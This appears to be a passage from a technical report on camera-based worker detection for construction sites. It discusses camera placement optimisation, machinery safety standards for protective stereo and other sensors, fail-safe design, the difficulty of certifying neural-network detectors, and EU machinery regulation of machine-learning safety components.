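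In *Camera Placement Optimization for Vision-based Monitoring on Construction Sites*, Kim, Ham and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to a 70 by 30 metre site with two unfinished buildings and three $500 cameras. They divided the site into 8,400 half-metre square cells and gave work zones a weight of 3, travel paths and material stores 2, and other ground 1. Their program treated any cell behind an obstacle on a camera's line of sight as hidden. It then repeatedly combined and altered the best layouts it had found. The final layout raised weighted coverage from 45.7% to 87.1% without adding a camera.

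This is a rare before-and-after comparison with numbers, but both figures come from a map. Kim and colleagues did not move the real cameras and count how many more workers a detector found. The map is also flat, so it ignores the height of masts and obstacles.

Another problem is that their printed formula adds a cell's weight once for every camera that sees the cell. In the small example, A and C would score 14 points and A and B only 12, so the pair that leaves the excavation unseen would be selected. If their program followed the formula exactly, the 87.1% may include some ground twice.

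Overlap is still useful on a dirty site because a second camera can cover an area while the first one is muddy. A planner who wants this backup should require two views of the most dangerous cells instead of rewarding overlap everywhere.

Larger sites have too many possible layouts to check one by one. With 100 positions and 12 directions at each, there are 1,200 options for a single camera and about 287 million combinations of three. *Efficient Mathematical Programming Formulation and Algorithmic Framework for Optimal Camera Placement* (2024) notes that even simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Its program starts with a limited set of options and adds new ones in promising places, such as those that would cover blind areas. It achieved coverage similar to that of a baseline method while using 30 to 70% as many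 options.

A construction site also changes while the cameras stay in place. *Optimal Camera Placement for Monitoring Safety in Metro Station Construction Work* (2018) accounts for the walls and supports that appear as excavation proceeds. In a case study, its layouts gave better coverage than the original plan. A site could repeat the calculation for each phase of the work and move cameras when the added coverage justifies the labour.

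Walking the site is a simple way to check the result. Ruff (2003), in *Evaluation of Systems to Monitor Blind Areas Behind Trucks*, marked a 9 by 14 metre grid behind a truck, with test points every 76 cm. A person walked along the lines towards the truck, and markers on the ground showed where each system started and stopped detecting the person. The person also crouched near the tyres, since a worker may kneel there. In the later trials, Ruff noted that a camera high on a dump truck might miss someone crouching close behind it, so raising a camera can remove one blind area and create another.

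## Safety standards for sensors that protect people from machines

Clean lenses and better lamps help a camera show workers clearly. Safety standards specify what a machine must do when its sensor can no longer detect people.

An advisory camera shows an excavator driver the area behind the machine or sends an alert to a supervisor, and a person decides how to respond. If the camera misses a worker, the driver may still see them in a mirror. A protective camera is part of the machine's control system and can, for example, stop a robot when someone steps too close, without a person having to react. People may enter the area because they expect the robot to stop, so a missed detection can lead directly to an injury. The same camera and neural network could do either job, but the maker has to prove far more before the camera can be used for protection.

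### What a performance level promises

Designers work out how reliable a safety function has to be from how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The standard ISO 13849-1 expresses the required reliability as a performance level (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 expresses it as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures. PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, allows less than one per million hours. A device that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, would fail dangerously less than once in 114 years on average. A company with 1,000 such devices could still have almost nine dangerous failures a year.

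The failure rate mainly covers parts that break, such as a relay that sticks. Design errors have no comparable rate, so the standards prescribe development and testing methods to prevent them. A camera can therefore have very reliable electronics and still miss every worker in a faded vest. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard for protective sensors, notes that the general safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect its object under particular environmental conditions.

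### Why a blinded sensor has to stop the machine

A light curtain, a common protective device in factories, sends beams of light across an opening to a row of receivers. The machine runs only while the receivers detect the light. It stops when a hand interrupts a beam, and also when thick dirt covers a lens or a lamp breaks, because the device responds to any missing light as if a person were in the opening.

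A camera that looks for people stops the machine when it detects someone, so if mud covers the lens and the camera detects no one, the machine keeps running. To be as safe as a light curtain, which stops the machine whenever its beams are blocked, the camera has to keep checking that it could detect a person, and it has to stop the machine when that check fails.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) applies this logic to stereo cameras in its 2022 technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in *Safety of Machinery* (2024). The stereo camera device has at least two output switches, which turn off when an object enters the protected zone or the power fails. Some faults, such as ageing parts that weaken detection, must also cause a lock-out, which keeps the device from returning to normal operation.

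A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and an object appears at a slightly different position in each picture. The difference p, in pixels, gives the distance to the object:

Z = fB/p,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the spacing between the lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.2 metres, a difference of 50 pixels puts a worker 4 metres away. If a knock turns one camera and reduces the difference to 45 pixels, the device places the same worker at 4.44 metres, perhaps outside the protected zone.

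For this reason, the specification covers only devices with a fixed lens spacing, fixed viewing directions and a fixed focal length, which excludes cameras that zoom or pan. Any part that could weaken detection if it shifted must be held in place by more than friction.

Fixed optics also make it easier for the device to check itself. It can continuously measure the distance to the floor and stop the machine when mud or darkness prevents the measurement. The specification lets the maker choose the method of checking. Measuring the distance to the floor would be harder on a construction site, where the background keeps changing, or on a moving machine, which the specification does not cover.

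### The tests for stereo cameras

The tests use standard objects in place of people. The object for whole-body detection is a ball up to 200 mm across on a thin rod, and the object for finger detection is a cylinder 14 mm thick. The objects are black, grey, white or retroreflective, and the device has to detect them whether they are still or moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. One test puts a grey object in front of a grey background, which is similar to a dusty worker in front of concrete.

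| Condition | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 100 to 1,500 lux | The device keeps working |
| Strong lamps | 3,000 lux on the background or the device | No dangerous failure |
| Direct sun | 100,000 lux on the background, by analysis or test | No dangerous failure |
| Fading light | Light reduced from 100 lux until the device switches off | No dangerous failure |
| Dirt on the window | Chosen after an analysis of the design | Off within the response time if detection is lost, or within 5 seconds if it is weakened |
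| Covered window | A 10 mm opaque spot, then a cover over the whole window | Off within 5 seconds, unless detection is unaffected |
| Thin object blocking the view | A 5 mm rod close to the camera | Detection continues, or the device stays off until the rod is gone |

A device can shut down and still meet the "no dangerous failure" criterion. In a mine at 5 lux, or outdoors at noon, a device that meets only the minimum requirements could keep the machine stopped. That is safe, but the site would get no work done, and someone might be tempted to bypass the device. A manufacturer can specify a wider range of light levels, but must then test the device at the limits of that range.

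The five-second limit also has to be read together with the distance between the protected zone and the machine. For whole-body detection, the specification calculates the distance as

S₀ = KT + C + C_tz + d.

The safety distance is (K × T) + C + C_tz + d, where K is a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, T is the time until the machine has stopped, C is an arm's reach of 850 mm, C_tz is an allowance for measurement error, and d is the size of the test object. If the machine takes half a second to stop, the allowance is 100 mm and the test object is 200 mm, the distance is 800 + 850 + 100 + 200 = 1,950 mm. If a device with weakened detection takes five seconds to shut down, a person walking at that speed covers 8 metres in that time and could reach the machine first.

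The risk is small if dirt and people rarely arrive at the same time. With ten splashes a day, the device would spend at most 50 seconds a day in this state, or 0.06% of the time. The risk is higher if the same event brings both, such as a worker opening a door and letting in a cloud of dust.

The test programme is weakest on dirt. The overview of minimum tests lists a dirty window and smoke or dust in the protected zone, but the detailed clause makes the choice of dirt tests, if any, depend on an analysis of the design. It also doesn't specify an amount of dust, so two laboratories could test very different conditions. The spot and rod tests are much easier to repeat because their dimensions are fixed.

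Even so, a time limit is valuable because the buyer of a certified stereo device knows it in advance. By contrast, the US road safety agency had to ask Tesla how long its cars take to recognise that their cameras are impaired.

### One miss in three million

Within the protected zone, the device must detect the test object with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which means missing it no more than about once in 3.4 million attempts. The detectors in the earlier experiments miss objects far more often than this.

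Proving such a high probability with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 10 million independent trials without a miss. The specification instead assumes that random errors in the measured distance follow a normal distribution, so the chance of an error exceeding five standard deviations in one direction is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is 20 mm, the maker adds a margin of 100 mm around the protected zone, plus an allowance for systematic errors.

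Moving the edge of the protective zone by 100 mm can allow for measurement error in a device that measures distance. A neural network that recognises people has no comparable margin, because it can miss a crouching or half-hidden worker in frame after frame, wherever the edge is set.

The test objects don't suit such a network either. A network trained to detect only people may rightly ignore a ball on a rod and fail the test. If the maker adds balls on rods to the training images, the network may pass and still miss workers. The specification doesn't cover complex classification of objects, so it includes no replacement test.

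The introduction to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022) recommends independent expert review even for stereo devices, and describes them as unsuitable for safety use without a high level of confidence.

### Outdoor sensors and sensors on moving machines

The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety of machinery* (2019), is broader. It applies where the standards for a particular kind of sensor are missing or incomplete, and it covers outdoor use and sensors that distinguish people from other objects. The 2026 draft would make it a full international standard. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027.

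A central idea in safety standards for these sensors is the dependability of the detection capability. CENELEC defines detection capability as the ability to detect something within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies, and dependability as the ability to perform as and when required. If a radar detects a person at 10 metres in a dry laboratory, it has some detection capability. To show that this capability is dependable, the maker also needs evidence that the radar still works in the rain, heat and vibration for which it is sold, and after years of use.

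The draft takes most of its environmental classes and tests from general IEC standards and adds its own where those standards have none. It also limits how often environmental interference may cause a dangerous loss of detection.

Under the draft's definition, a sensor can miss a worker in thick dust without losing its detection capability, if the manufacturer's limits of use exclude such dust. Somebody has to notice that the site exceeds those limits, so the manufacturer's instructions are as important as the test results.

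The draft divides the work between the sensor's maker and the integrator, who builds it into a larger system:

- The maker specifies which objects the sensor detects and under what conditions, tests it, and tells users how to mount it and what its limits are.
- The integrator checks that these limits fit the application. After combining several sensors, the integrator has to determine the detection capability, response time and limits of the combination, then verify and validate it.

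Dust can blind a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, so an integrator who multiplied the makers' miss rates would overestimate the protection. The draft has a table that caps the performance class of two combined sensors, and it requires the integrator to reassess dependability under the environmental conditions of the combined system.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), part 3 of the series, gives guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms. It covers the physical properties of the objects to be detected, such as their materials, and interference from nearby objects, which could include a steel mesh in front of a worker.

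### Learned detectors

In traditional safety engineering, designers list the faults they can anticipate and check the device's response to each. The stereo specification lists nine for an image sensor, including stuck pixels and a frozen image. A frozen image of an empty floor looks safe, so the device has to check that new images keep arriving.

Nobody can list all the ways a neural network with millions of parameters can fail. Even when its code and hardware work perfectly, it can miss a person because of an unusual combination of dust, posture and background. Eight conditions with three levels each give 6,561 combinations, and real dust varies continuously. The standard tests can show that a device handles certain known hazards, but they cover few of the conditions that occur on a site.

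Two features of the 2026 draft may help. The draft allows a sensor to report its confidence along with its decision, so that the machine can slow down when confidence is low. However, a network can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, so the maker would have to test the confidence values too. The draft also sets requirements for simulation models, including how to verify them. Simulation can cover many more conditions than a laboratory can, but in the factory experiments, simulated image damage poorly predicted the size of real losses.

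ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three groups. The first can follow existing safety standards directly, the second needs additional methods to provide the safety evidence, and the third has no known adequate methods. A deep network that detects people probably belongs in the second or third group. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements.

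TR 5469 also describes designs in which a simpler component supervises the AI. On a robot cell, a certified stereo camera could stop the robot for any object, while a learned detector slows the robot earlier when a person approaches. If the network misses the person, the stereo camera still stops the robot. But if the factory lets the network cancel stops for objects it classifies as cardboard boxes, the network becomes part of the safety function, because the robot would keep moving if the network mistook a crouching worker for a box.

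### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace the Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. It makes the fail-safe principle a legal duty by requiring that protective devices "shall remain fully effective or give a stop command". If one of their components fails, the failure must also stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting.

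Software sold separately to perform a safety function can count as a safety component under the EU machinery regulation. The regulation lists components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" as examples. An independent body must assess such components, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

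The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning on site, but it may not cover one that the maker trains once and then freezes. The risk assessment rules refer to the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale, which suggests a narrower reading that excludes frozen detectors. But a frozen network also gets its behaviour from machine learning, and its errors are just as hard to list in advance. A maker who relies on the narrower reading might avoid the compulsory independent assessment for self-evolving components, although the general safety requirements would still apply.

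The regulation has a stricter rule for a detector that adapts to a dirty lens. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. An adaptation that makes dim images easier to read could also cause the detector to treat a worker who appears faint in the image as background, so the maker would have to rule this out before the detector could adapt on site.

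An amending European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 exempts AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and places it under the machinery rules instead. The European Commission must add more detailed requirements to those rules for high-risk AI safety components. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, which address problems such as poor robustness and accuracy, and must apply by 2 August 2028, up to 18 months after the machinery regulation starts to apply. Until machinery standards for AI are available, makers can use standards recognised under the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.
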